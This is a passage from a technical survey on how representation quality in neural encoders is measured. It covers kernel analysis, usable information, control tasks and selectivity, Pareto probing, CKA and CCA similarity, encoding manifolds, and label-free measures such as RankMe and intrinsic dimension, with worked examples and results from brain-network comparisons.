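Kernel analysis removes the need to choose one regularisation strength, but the evaluator still has to choose a kernel. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge this, calling simplicity a highly subjective notion and using the kernel to define which functions count as simple. The Gaussian kernel favours labels that change smoothly between neighbouring points.

A different kernel can reverse the result for the same points and labels. Suppose an evaluator instead measures the similarity of the four corners by $(x_i^{\top}x_j)^2$, with the centre of the rectangle as the origin. After centring, the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the diagonal label. The error for that label is now 0 from the first component on, but that component explains none of the left-right label.

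The kernel also depends on a choice of distance, and the usual distance has the same weakness here as in the nearest-neighbour method. In the faint version of Example 2, the leading eigenvectors would follow the loud noise, and the signal would appear only in the weak ones. Kernel analysis would rate that representation as poor, although ordinary least squares classifies it perfectly. Choosing $\sigma$ from the data corrects for the overall scale of the features but not for differences in scale between them.

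Cadieu and colleagues use squared error partly because it is easy to compute. They also want a representation that keeps each category compact and far from the others to score higher than one that doesn't, even if a classifier could separate the categories equally well in both. Squared error makes the score stricter than accuracy. If the targets are +1 and −1 and every prediction is +0.2 or −0.2 with the right sign, the accuracy is 100% but the squared error is 0.64, so the precision is 0.36. Someone who needs only the right category may not want to penalise such predictions.

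The 2013 version also measures error on the data it was fitted to, so the error can only fall as $d$ grows, whether the extra components contain signal or chance patterns. Montavon and colleagues warn that the fit is well-posed only when $d$ is much smaller than $n$, yet the 2013 area includes every $d$ up to the total number of components. The lowest scores on the hard images, 0.52 and 0.53, are close to the 0.5 expected from random labels. IT scored 0.22 above that baseline, and AlexNet scored 0.25 above it.

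The area also depends on the number of images, even though the leading eigenvectors converge quickly. If the label is exactly the tenth eigenvector, the average of $1-e(d)$ is 0.91 with 100 images and 0.99 with 1,000, because nine components are a smaller share of the larger total. This affects comparisons between columns of the 2013 table, since the easy set had 490 images and the others had 1,960 each. The order within a column is unaffected because all its representations share the same images.

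### What the eigenvalues add

The curve $e(d)$ uses the eigenvalues only to order the eigenvectors. Suppose the rectangle is 1.1 units wide instead of 2, with $\sigma$ still at 1. The first eigenvector still separates left from right, so the errors are still 0, 0, 0. But its eigenvalue falls from 1.39 to 0.73. With $\lambda=1$, kernel ridge regression leaves 18% of the label's squared length unexplained in the wide rectangle and 33% in the narrow one. Only the 2014 version can detect this difference.

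Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out exactly what else is needed to predict a learning curve. They describe a task by the share of the label contained in the first $d$ eigenfunctions, which corresponds to $1-e(d)$. Without label noise, and with $W_i$ as the share along eigenfunction $i$, the expected error after $p$ examples, as a fraction of the error before training, is

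$$E(p)=\sum_i W_i\,\frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{(p s_i+\kappa)^2}.$$

The quantities $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ depend on the eigenvalues, the penalty and $p$, and are the same for every eigenfunction. The last factor shrinks fastest where the eigenvalue $s_i$ is large, so a kernel method learns the leading components first. In this theory, the shares $W_i$, the eigenvalues and the label noise determine the whole learning curve at a given penalty.

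Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits. The kernel's eigenvalues were similar for telling 0 from 1 and for telling 8 from 9, but the leading eigenfunctions captured more of the first task, and its error fell faster with more examples, as predicted. They also proved that, for two tasks with the same kernel and data, if the leading $d$ eigenfunctions capture at least as large a share of one task as of the other for every $d$, that task has lower relative error at every training-set size. Two encoders usually give different eigenvalues, so a higher curve for one does not guarantee faster learning.

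Montavon and Müller suggested reading $e(d)$ as a learning curve, with small $d$ standing for a few labelled examples and large $d$ for many. The formula shows that this is only roughly right, because $p$ examples do not correspond to a fixed number of components. *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a case where the approach fails completely because the kernels have the same eigenvectors and differ only in their eigenvalues. Their curves were identical, although the kernels generalised differently. The paper also found that the curves were hard to tell apart on real datasets.

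### What later work kept

The projection onto eigenvectors is now used mainly in theoretical work. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) tracks a network during training by measuring the share of a task that the leading components leave unexplained. When the task was to separate animate from inanimate objects, the top component explained more of the label as training went on. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (2022) applies the same kind of theory to neurons and finds that a good match between the neural code and the task is crucial for learning from few examples.

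Researchers who compare networks with cortex now mostly predict the responses of neurons from the network's features, instead of predicting an image's category from neurons and from networks. Cadieu and colleagues did both in 2014, and the results differed sharply. V4 was much worse than the networks at separating categories, but predicted IT responses about as well as the networks did. Zeiler and Fergus's network matched IT on categories but failed to predict over 40% of the non-noise variation in IT responses. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

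Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, combined the two approaches. They replaced the labels in the formula above with neural responses and applied it to 516 layers from 32 networks. The predicted errors closely matched those of actual ridge regressions, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for the earlier areas V1 and V2.

The formula let them swap the eigenvalues of two layers while keeping each layer's shares $W_i$, or swap the shares while keeping the eigenvalues. Late layers predict IT better than early ones, mainly because their eigenvectors match the IT responses better. Early layers predict V1 better, mainly because of their eigenvalues. A curve of $e(d)$ alone would not have shown the reason in V1. They also found that networks with similar total errors could differ in whether the error was concentrated in a few components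 or spread over many, which a single score cannot show.

Recent studies have kept some of the 2014 precautions in other forms. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 networks by how well they predict IT responses to 22,248 images. It reduces every network to 50 dimensions so that the feature counts match, and chooses the ridge penalty by cross-validation for each fit. It handles noise by discarding unreliable recording sites and estimating the highest correlation that the noise in each remaining site would allow, rather than by adding noise to the networks. The median of these estimates is 0.71 in one monkey and 0.83 in the other. This method avoids damaging the networks' features, but it works only when the noisy recordings are the target of the prediction and not its input.

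The small number of recorded neurons is still a problem for other comparisons. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that it makes a network and a brain area look less similar than they are. Kang and colleagues estimate the similarity for the whole population mathematically, so they don't have to cut the network down to the size of the sample.

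Everyday evaluations have largely stopped plotting accuracy against complexity. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* chooses its networks by Brain-Score, which combines tests of how well a network matches neural responses and behaviour. Canatar and colleagues found that their ridge regressions ranked networks much as Brain-Score's regression method does. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* trains a standard linear probe on the layer of its model that corresponds to IT, and reports 37.28% accuracy on ImageNet. It repeats the probe's training with three random seeds, which measures how accuracy varies with the seed but not with complexity.

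Some studies still compare decoding accuracy directly. *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex* reports that the spatial frequency of an image, or how fine its detail is, can be decoded significantly more accurately from networks than from IT recordings. Given the 2014 results, it is unclear how much of this gap would remain if the networks and recordings had equal numbers of features and equal noise.

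The recordings may also contain more than Cadieu and colleagues extracted. They averaged each response over 100 milliseconds, which discards any information in its timing. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) decoded object categories from IT with small recurrent networks that could follow the response over time, and accuracy was higher than with the average from 70 to 170 milliseconds. Both earlier comparisons used that same window, so both probably underestimated IT.

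## Measures taken over many classifiers or many tasks

Kernel analysis covers many levels of complexity, but only for one kind of function. Other measures use a whole probe family, several families at once, or probes trained on meaningless labels. Scores of similarity between two representations involve no particular task, but some are averages over a very large set of tasks.

### Usable information

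Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a probe family $\mathcal V$. Each member $f$ of the family turns a feature vector $r$ into a probability for every label, written $f[r](y)$. The family must also allow a probe to ignore the features and give the same probabilities for every input. The lowest expected loss that the family can reach is

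$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log f[r](y)\right],$$

and usable information is the amount by which the features reduce that loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the probe sees no features. Usable information is never negative, and it is zero if the features and the label are independent. Usable information equals mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function. It is proportional to the $R^2$ of linear regression if the label is a number and $\mathcal V$ contains Gaussian predictions with a mean linear in the features and a fixed variance.

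For a small example, suppose a feature $x$ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the label is positive for −2 and 2. Logistic regression on $x$ can do no better than even odds, because any weight that helps with the positive values hurts at least as much with the negative ones. Squaring the feature gives 1 or 4, which a simple threshold separates. The table compares both versions with a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time, in bits:

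| Representation | Linear probes | Quadratic probes |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy copy of the label | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Squaring raises the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit, although it adds no mutual information. The data processing inequality therefore does not apply to usable information, which is why the measure can score an encoder's output above its input. The ranking also depends on the probe family, since the noisy copy ranks above $x$ with linear probes but below it with quadratic probes.

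For a given set of labels, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the same for every representation, so ranking encoders by linearly usable information is the same as ranking them by the loss of an unpenalised logistic regression with unlimited data. The measure does not depend on a penalty or sample size, but it still depends on the probe family.

Both return when an evaluator has to estimate the value from data. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if the family is not too complex. For linear predictions of a single number, with features, labels and weights all limited to a length of 1, their formula requires about 120,000 examples to guarantee an error below 0.1 nats with 95% confidence. The largest possible value in this case is 0.5 nats. Actual errors are usually much smaller than worst-case bounds. But the guarantee needs the limit on the weights, and that limit makes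 the scale of the features matter again. With weights no longer than 1, the faint signal in Example 2 could change a prediction by at most 0.1.

### Random labels as a control

A flexible probe may score well because it has learned the task from its training labels, with little help from how the encoder arranged the features. Control tasks, the random-label tests mentioned earlier, measure how much a probe can learn in this way. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) builds one for part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. Each word gets a random tag that the probe has to memorise, so the probe can only guess for words missing from the training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

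These are the results for the first context-dependent layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, through 10 intermediate numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The network therefore used its extra capacity almost entirely to memorise words. Shrinking the hidden layer, using fewer training sentences or penalising large weights made the networks more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, mostly did not improve selectivity.

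Selectivity can also change how representations rank. Hewitt and Liang compared two ELMo layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors:

| Representation | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, network | Selectivity, linear | Selectivity, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 97.3% | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 97.0% | 31.4 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 97.1% | 20.6 | 1.6 |

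Layer 2 and the untrained network swap places in the accuracy ranking when the probe changes, but layer 2 ranks first and the untrained network last by selectivity with both probes. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which helps a probe that relies on memorizing them.

But selectivity is not always more stable than accuracy. In the second task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on, accuracy ranked the layers in the same order with both probes, and selectivity did not. Layer 1 was slightly more selective with the simpler probe (6.7 against 6.2) and less selective with the network (−1.0 against 1.4).

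### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that the random control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal solution to that task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although Pimentel and colleagues regard memorising words as part of knowing a language.

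Selectivity also does not measure the probe alone, because accuracy on the random tags depends on how easily the representation's features identify the word. Suppose someone adds features that identify each word to an encoder. A probe can ignore them, so the best achievable accuracy on the real tags cannot fall, but the random tags become easier and selectivity drops. An evaluator who ranks encoders by selectivity would then place this encoder below the original, even though it contains more information.

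*Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtains the tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by that gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels.

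Pimentel and colleagues propose changing the features instead of the labels. Their control function replaces each context-dependent vector with a fixed vector for the word, and the evaluator measures how much information this loses. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two controls are nearly equivalent. If both use logarithmic loss, the error of each is the difference between how badly the probe fits the real task and how badly it fits the control. The error is small if the probe fits both about equally well, but nobody can calculate either quantity.

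The experiments support this less than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. Over more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion had similar correlations with each other, from 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are near zero, so the choice of criterion could easily change which probe an evaluator selects. The derivation also treats the random labels as independent of the features, although each word determines its random label and the word can usually be identified from the features.

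A control is more convincing when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning recovers the right answer. Copying states from early in the chain works more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which a probe can't tell apart by position alone. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average ROC-AUC (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

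### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces random labels with two reference points. The floor is the best $R^2$ that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best that the encoder's full input allows. The adjusted score is

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. The adjusted score measures where the probe's $R^2$ lies between a ceiling and a floor, with the floor based only on the sampling error reported for each study. When the data changed so that sampling error dominated, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the adjusted score went from 0.78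 to 0.82. The network was still extracting about the same share of the available information, and $R^2$ fell because the data contained less information about the target.

This adjustment helps with comparisons between datasets, but it cannot change how encoders with the same input rank on one task, because they share the same floor and ceiling. It can change a ranking by average score over several tasks, because it gives more weight to tasks with little room between floor and ceiling. The evaluator also has to decide which inputs belong in the floor.

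### Accuracy against probe complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) report results for both simple and powerful probes instead of choosing between them. They train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If one representation's frontier is higher than another's everywhere, its best probes are more accurate at every level of complexity. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, gives a single score, but they advise reporting it only together with the curves.

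The method requires a measure of complexity. For linear probes with a weight matrix $W$, they use either its rank or its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. They vary the nuclear norm by training with the objective

$$-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_*$$

at 50 values of $\lambda$. For neural networks, they shuffle the labels of the individual training examples and measure how many the probe can still memorise. Shuffled labels measure the kind of capacity that Cover calculated for linear classifiers, so a probe that gets more room to memorise from extra features counts as more complex.

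With the nuclear norm, the fixed word vectors of fastText beat BERT on part-of-speech tags at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. So did one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. *Pareto Probing* calls such results nonsensical and blames the task, since a lookup table alone gets 72% to 87% of the tags right. It recommends full dependency parsing instead, where the probe has to recover the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. With shuffled labels as the measure of complexity, the hypervolumes for parsing were:

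| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

BERT came first in every language except Marathi, which has a very small training set. The results for tags may still be right. Someone who only needs tags in Turkish and wants a small classifier may be better off with fastText, and changing the task until the expected encoder wins would hide that.

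The one-hot result is weaker evidence because the one-hot vectors were trained together with the probe, while all the other representations stayed fixed. The vectors could therefore have learned to group words by tag, which the penalty on $W$ would not measure. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the features, since multiplying them by 10 allows the same predictions with a tenth of the norm. Limiting the rank, which does not depend on scale, showed a similar trend, so scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Pareto Probing* acknowledges that the choice of complexity measure affects the conclusions.

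### The best score within a capacity limit

Zaiem and colleagues write down what a speech benchmark would ideally report instead of the error of one prescribed kind of probe:

$$\min_{\mathcal F\in\mathcal P}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F\cap\mathcal C} E(f\circ\phi).$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of all probe families, $\mathcal C$ contains the probes within a capacity limit, and $E(f\circ\phi)$ is the test error of probe $f$ on encoder $\phi$. Every encoder would get the probe that suits it best, which would prevent reversals like those in their speech experiments. But they point out that nobody can compute this minimum, because that would require training every known architecture within the limit for every encoder and task.

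A benchmark can report the lowest error across a few probe families. This error is an upper bound on the true minimum, and the bound may be tighter for encoders that suit the chosen probes. The benchmark should select the probe on validation data, because the lowest of many test errors partly reflects luck.

Capacity is hard to limit because the number of parameters, the obvious measure, can be misleading. On MAE features, a small attentive probe beat a linear probe that had almost four times as many parameters. Without a limit, the score would again favour the raw input.

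### Comparing representations without choosing a task

All these measures assume a task. Scores of representational similarity compare two representations of the same inputs directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each representation and correlates the two lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of features, with one row per input and each column shifted to a mean of zero, linear CKA is

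$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the features in $X$ and a weighted sum of those in $Y$ that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For two representations with $N$ features each, the usual score is the mean squared correlation, $\frac1N\sum_i\rho_i^2$, where $\rho_i$ is the correlation of the $i$-th pair.

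Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA and CCA both measure how well linear probes agree. Let $z$ be a list of target values, one for each of the $M$ inputs. The probe on $X$ chooses its weights $w$ to maximise

$$\frac1M z^{\top}Xw-\frac12 w^{\top}G(X)\,w.$$

The first term rewards predictions that follow the target, and $G(X)$ determines the penalty. The solution is $w^*=\frac1M G(X)^{-1}X^{\top}z$, so the predictions are $Xw^*=K_Xz$, with $K_X=\frac1M XG(X)^{-1}X^{\top}$. The same steps for $Y$ give predictions $Yv^*=K_Yz$. The agreement between the two probes is the inner product of their predictions, $z^{\top}K_XK_Yz$. If the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $\mathbb E[zz^{\top}]=I$, and the average over targets is

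$$\mathbb E\,\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=\operatorname{Tr}(K_XK_Y).$$

Dividing by the geometric mean of each representation's average agreement with itself puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If $G(X)$ is a constant times the identity matrix, the result is linear CKA. If $G(X)$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the result is the CCA score. Adding $\lambda$ times the identity to the covariance matrix gives ridge regression. The average squared distance between the predictions is then the square of GULP, another published measure.

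CKA and CCA therefore correspond to opposite ends of the regularisation scale. The CKA probe weights each feature by its covariance with the target, as ridge regression does with a very strong penalty. The CCA probe is ordinary least squares. The representations from Example 2 show how much this matters, assuming that signal and noise are uncorrelated in the sample:

| Pair | Linear CKA | CCA | Can least squares read the label? |
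|---|---|---|---|
| Faint version and loud version | 0.0002 | 1 | From both |
| Faint version and its noise feature alone | 0.99999999 | 0.71 | Only from the faint version |

By CKA, two versions that convert exactly into each other have almost nothing in common, while a representation with a perfectly readable label is almost identical to pure noise. CCA handles both pairs better, because it gives the quiet feature as much weight as the loud one. The same insensitivity to scale is a weakness when the quiet features contain only noise. (The value of 0.71 uses the general formula, since the two representations differ in size.)

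Both CKA probes predict the label perfectly up to scale when it is the target, even though the CKA in the first row is low. Their predictions differ when the target is random, because a random target correlates slightly with both the signal and the noise. The probe on the faint version then mostly reproduces the noise, and the probe on the loud version mostly reproduces the signal.

### What the average over tasks leaves out

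Under the assumption that $\mathbb E[zz^{\top}]=I$, the average includes tasks that few people would set. Two nearly identical photographs get uncorrelated targets, whereas in a real task they would usually have the same label. For tasks with a different $K_z=\mathbb E[zz^{\top}]$, Harvey and colleagues give the average agreement as $\operatorname{Tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$. An evaluator who knows the intended tasks can use this version, although it is no longer CKA or CCA.

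High agreement also does not imply high accuracy, since two encoders can have a CKA of 1 and both be useless for the task. A low value does not indicate which encoder is better. The score can rank encoders only by their resemblance to a reference, such as a brain area. The result applies only to linear regression on a fixed set of inputs, and Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers such as SVMs and logistic regression to future work.

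They also relate the average to Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation. With suitably normalised features, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the probes' predictions are close on average. The reverse holds only if the difference between the representations is concentrated in a few dimensions.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measure similarity relative to a family of probes. They predict each representation from the other with functions from that family and take the lower $R^2$. Enlarging the family can raise this score but never lower it, so two representations may count as different when the family is rotations and identical when it is all linear maps. When the family contained rotations with a change of scale, the scores closely tracked CKA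 ($R^2 = 0.94$) and RSA ($R^2 = 0.91$) across layers of fully connected networks.

They also tested whether similar representations work equally well. They attached a layer of one network to the later layers of another through a trained linear map and compared the combined network's accuracy with that of the intact network. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1 as similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity did just as well, because a network can discard irrelevant details and still solve the task.

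Almudévar and Ortega conclude that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for similar function. Their proof of sufficiency requires that each representation can be recovered exactly from the other. The second pair in the table shows why a score close to 1 is not enough. The noise feature alone explains 99.99% of the variance in the faint version but contains no information about the label. Such cases are probably rare in their experiments because all the networks were trained with labels, which tends to make the relevant features large. They did not test transformers or compare networks of different types.

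### Agreement in decoding without agreement in encoding

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, object that similarity scores cannot show how function is divided among individual units. The scores treat each input as a point whose coordinates are the units' responses. Bertram and colleagues instead treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs. These points form what they call the encoding manifold, which may consist of separate clusters of specialised units or a continuous range.

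They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an extra loss that pulled units with the same preferred digit towards similar responses. All the networks were about 98.5% accurate. To compare the clouds of units, they used a score based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which tests how well the distances within one cloud can be matched to those within another. The table gives the average similarity to ordinary networks, over 20 training runs of each kind:

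| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of the encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Measured by RSA and CKA, the clustered networks were as similar to the ordinary ones as the ordinary ones were to each other. But the clustered networks had units that responded more selectively to individual digits, and they were less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%).

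CKA is insensitive to rotation by definition. Rotating the features can mix the units completely, but it leaves every inner product between inputs unchanged, so the CKA between the original and rotated features is 1. Linear probes with a penalty on $\lVert w\rVert^2$ are also unaffected by rotation, so this insensitivity hardly matters to someone who wants to train such a probe. It is a serious problem for anyone who takes a high CKA as evidence that a network and a brain area work in the same way.

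Bertram and colleagues also compared small groups of neurons with the full populations they came from. In several sets of brain recordings, RSA and CKA stayed near their maximum with only 5% of the neurons, even when these were chosen at random. By contrast, in one set of recordings from mouse visual cortex, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 0.80 for neurons spread over the whole encoding manifold to 0.20 for neurons from a few local clusters. An ordinary classifier thus revealed a loss that the similarity scores did not show. Bertram and colleagues do not reject those scores or claim that encoding manifolds identify the circuits that cause a network's behaviour.

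### The choices that remain

Every measure in this section depends on which inputs the evaluator uses. Beyond that, each one removes some of the choices behind an ordinary probe score and keeps or adds others:

| Measure | Choice removed | Choices kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| Usable information | Penalty and amount of data, in the definition but not in the estimate | Probe family, task |
| Selectivity | None, but it corrects for memorisation | Probe and its settings, task, design of the random labels |
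| Floor and ceiling | None, but it corrects for how predictable the target is | Probe, task, inputs that define the floor |
| Accuracy–complexity frontier | A single level of complexity | Measure of complexity, range of probes, task |
| Best score within a limit | Probe family | Capacity limit, amount of data, task |
| CKA | A single task | Linear readout with a very strong penalty, distribution of tasks |
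| CCA | A single task, scale of the features | Linear readout without a penalty, distribution of tasks |
| Similarity of encoding manifolds | Task and readout | Method of building and comparing the manifolds |

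## Geometric and label-free measures

Some evaluators measure how the feature vectors are arranged so that they don't have to choose a probe. Some of these geometric measures use labels. The label-free ones appeal to people choosing among hundreds of public encoders for unlabelled data. But developers usually validate such measures against probe accuracy, so the choice of probe still matters.

### DirectProbe, an early attempt

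Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, were working in the period of BERT and ELMo, and their method is now mainly of historical interest. They had found that the accuracy of one small network could vary by almost 8 points between training runs on the same features. They proposed to study all the classifiers that fit the training data instead of a single one. Nobody can list all of those, so DirectProbe approximates the space between the classes by grouping the labelled points:

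1. Treat every training example as a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest.
3. Undo the merge if the new cluster's convex hull (the smallest convex region around its points) overlaps the hull of a cluster with a different label.
4. Repeat until no further merge is possible.

If this leaves one cluster per label, a hyperplane can separate any two classes. The original features in Example 1 would give at least four clusters for two labels, because each class occupies two opposite quadrants.

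The number of clusters equalled the number of labels in 24 of 25 combinations of language model and task. The exception was RoBERTa-large on parts of speech, which had 1,487 clusters for 17 labels, even though a linear SVM misclassified only about five of the 16,860 training words. Evidently, a few hard-to-classify points can greatly change the number of clusters.

A low count is also weak evidence of good features. In the task of identifying 46 roles of prepositions, each pair of labels had about 186 training examples on average, and every encoder had at least 768 features. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane could separate that many points even with random labels. A low count does not mean that a linear probe will do best on new data either, since the most accurate classifier was linear in only 7 of the 25 combinations.

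The distances between clusters were more informative. On semantic relations, the closest 20 of the 45 pairs of labels accounted for 93% of the best classifier's errors. Class size may explain some of this, since adding examples to a class can only bring its hull closer to the others, and common classes also produce more errors. Fine-tuning BERT for this task increased the smallest distance from 0.42 to 4.73 and accuracy from 86.9% to 90.0%. But multiplying all the features by 10 would increase every distance tenfold without making the classes easier to separate.

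Zhou and Srikumar also assigned each test example to its nearest cluster and compared the accuracy with that of the best of 21 trained classifiers. Across the five language models, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.99 on four tasks but only 0.54 on semantic relations, where the nearest-cluster method was 5 to 9 points less accurate. The method took between 7 minutes and 6 hours per task, while tuning and training the classifiers took about 2 to 31 hours.

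DirectProbe still uses classifiers, despite its subtitle, "Studying Representations without Classifiers". It calculates the distance between two clusters by training a linear SVM and measuring its margin, and the nearest-cluster rule is itself a classifier.

*The Confidence Score* (Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt, 2026) returns to the idea that one class may form several clusters. Its measure adds up each example's similarity to the other examples in each class, then checks how well these totals match the labels. For eight points in two classes, with each point similar to just one other point of its class, the score is a perfect 1. CKA with an ideal kernel, in which all members of a class are equally similar, is only 0.58, although a kernel classifier makes no mistakes. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt validated the score against the accuracy of kernel classifiers on small tabular datasets and handwritten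 digits, and left neural network features to future work.

### Effective rank

The other measures need no labels. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed one for encoders trained without labels, which sometimes suffer from dimensional collapse: their features vary in only a few directions. RankMe estimates how many directions the features really use. If $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the singular values of the feature matrix, which for centred features are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal directions, then

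$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9, because most of the variation is in one direction. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a higher effective rank predicts better performance on later tasks, and developers could use it to choose training settings without labels.

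RankMe doesn't measure what the directions contain. In Example 2, both versions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, with signal and noise swapped, so RankMe is 1.06 for both. But the nearest-neighbour probe was 63% accurate on one version and 100% on the other.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the surface where the features lie, even if that surface is curved. Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

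The TwoNN estimator needs only each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and second-nearest neighbour, $r_2$. If the points are spread evenly over a small $d$-dimensional region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball with a radius $m$ times smaller has $m^{-d}$ of the volume. The ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ therefore exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$, which gives the density $d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}$. For $N$ points, the log-likelihood is

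$$N\ln d-(d+1)\sum_i\ln\mu_i,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\mu_i}.$$

For example, the logarithms of the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 add up to 1.38, so the estimate is $4/1.38\approx2.9$. In 20 dimensions the average logarithm is only 0.05, so the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first. Rescaling all the features by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged.

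A lower intrinsic dimension is supposed to be better, possibly because an encoder that discards irrelevant variation leaves fewer ways for its features to vary. Features can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective rank, because a curved surface of low dimension can extend in many directions.

### A test on 260 image encoders

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared seven label-free measures on 260 image encoders, of which 209 were trained with labels, 32 without them, and 19 in both ways. The study used six datasets of objects, food, flowers, scenes and satellite images, and correlated each measure with the accuracy of a linear least-squares classifier with a very small fixed penalty and the accuracy of a 1-nearest-neighbour probe.

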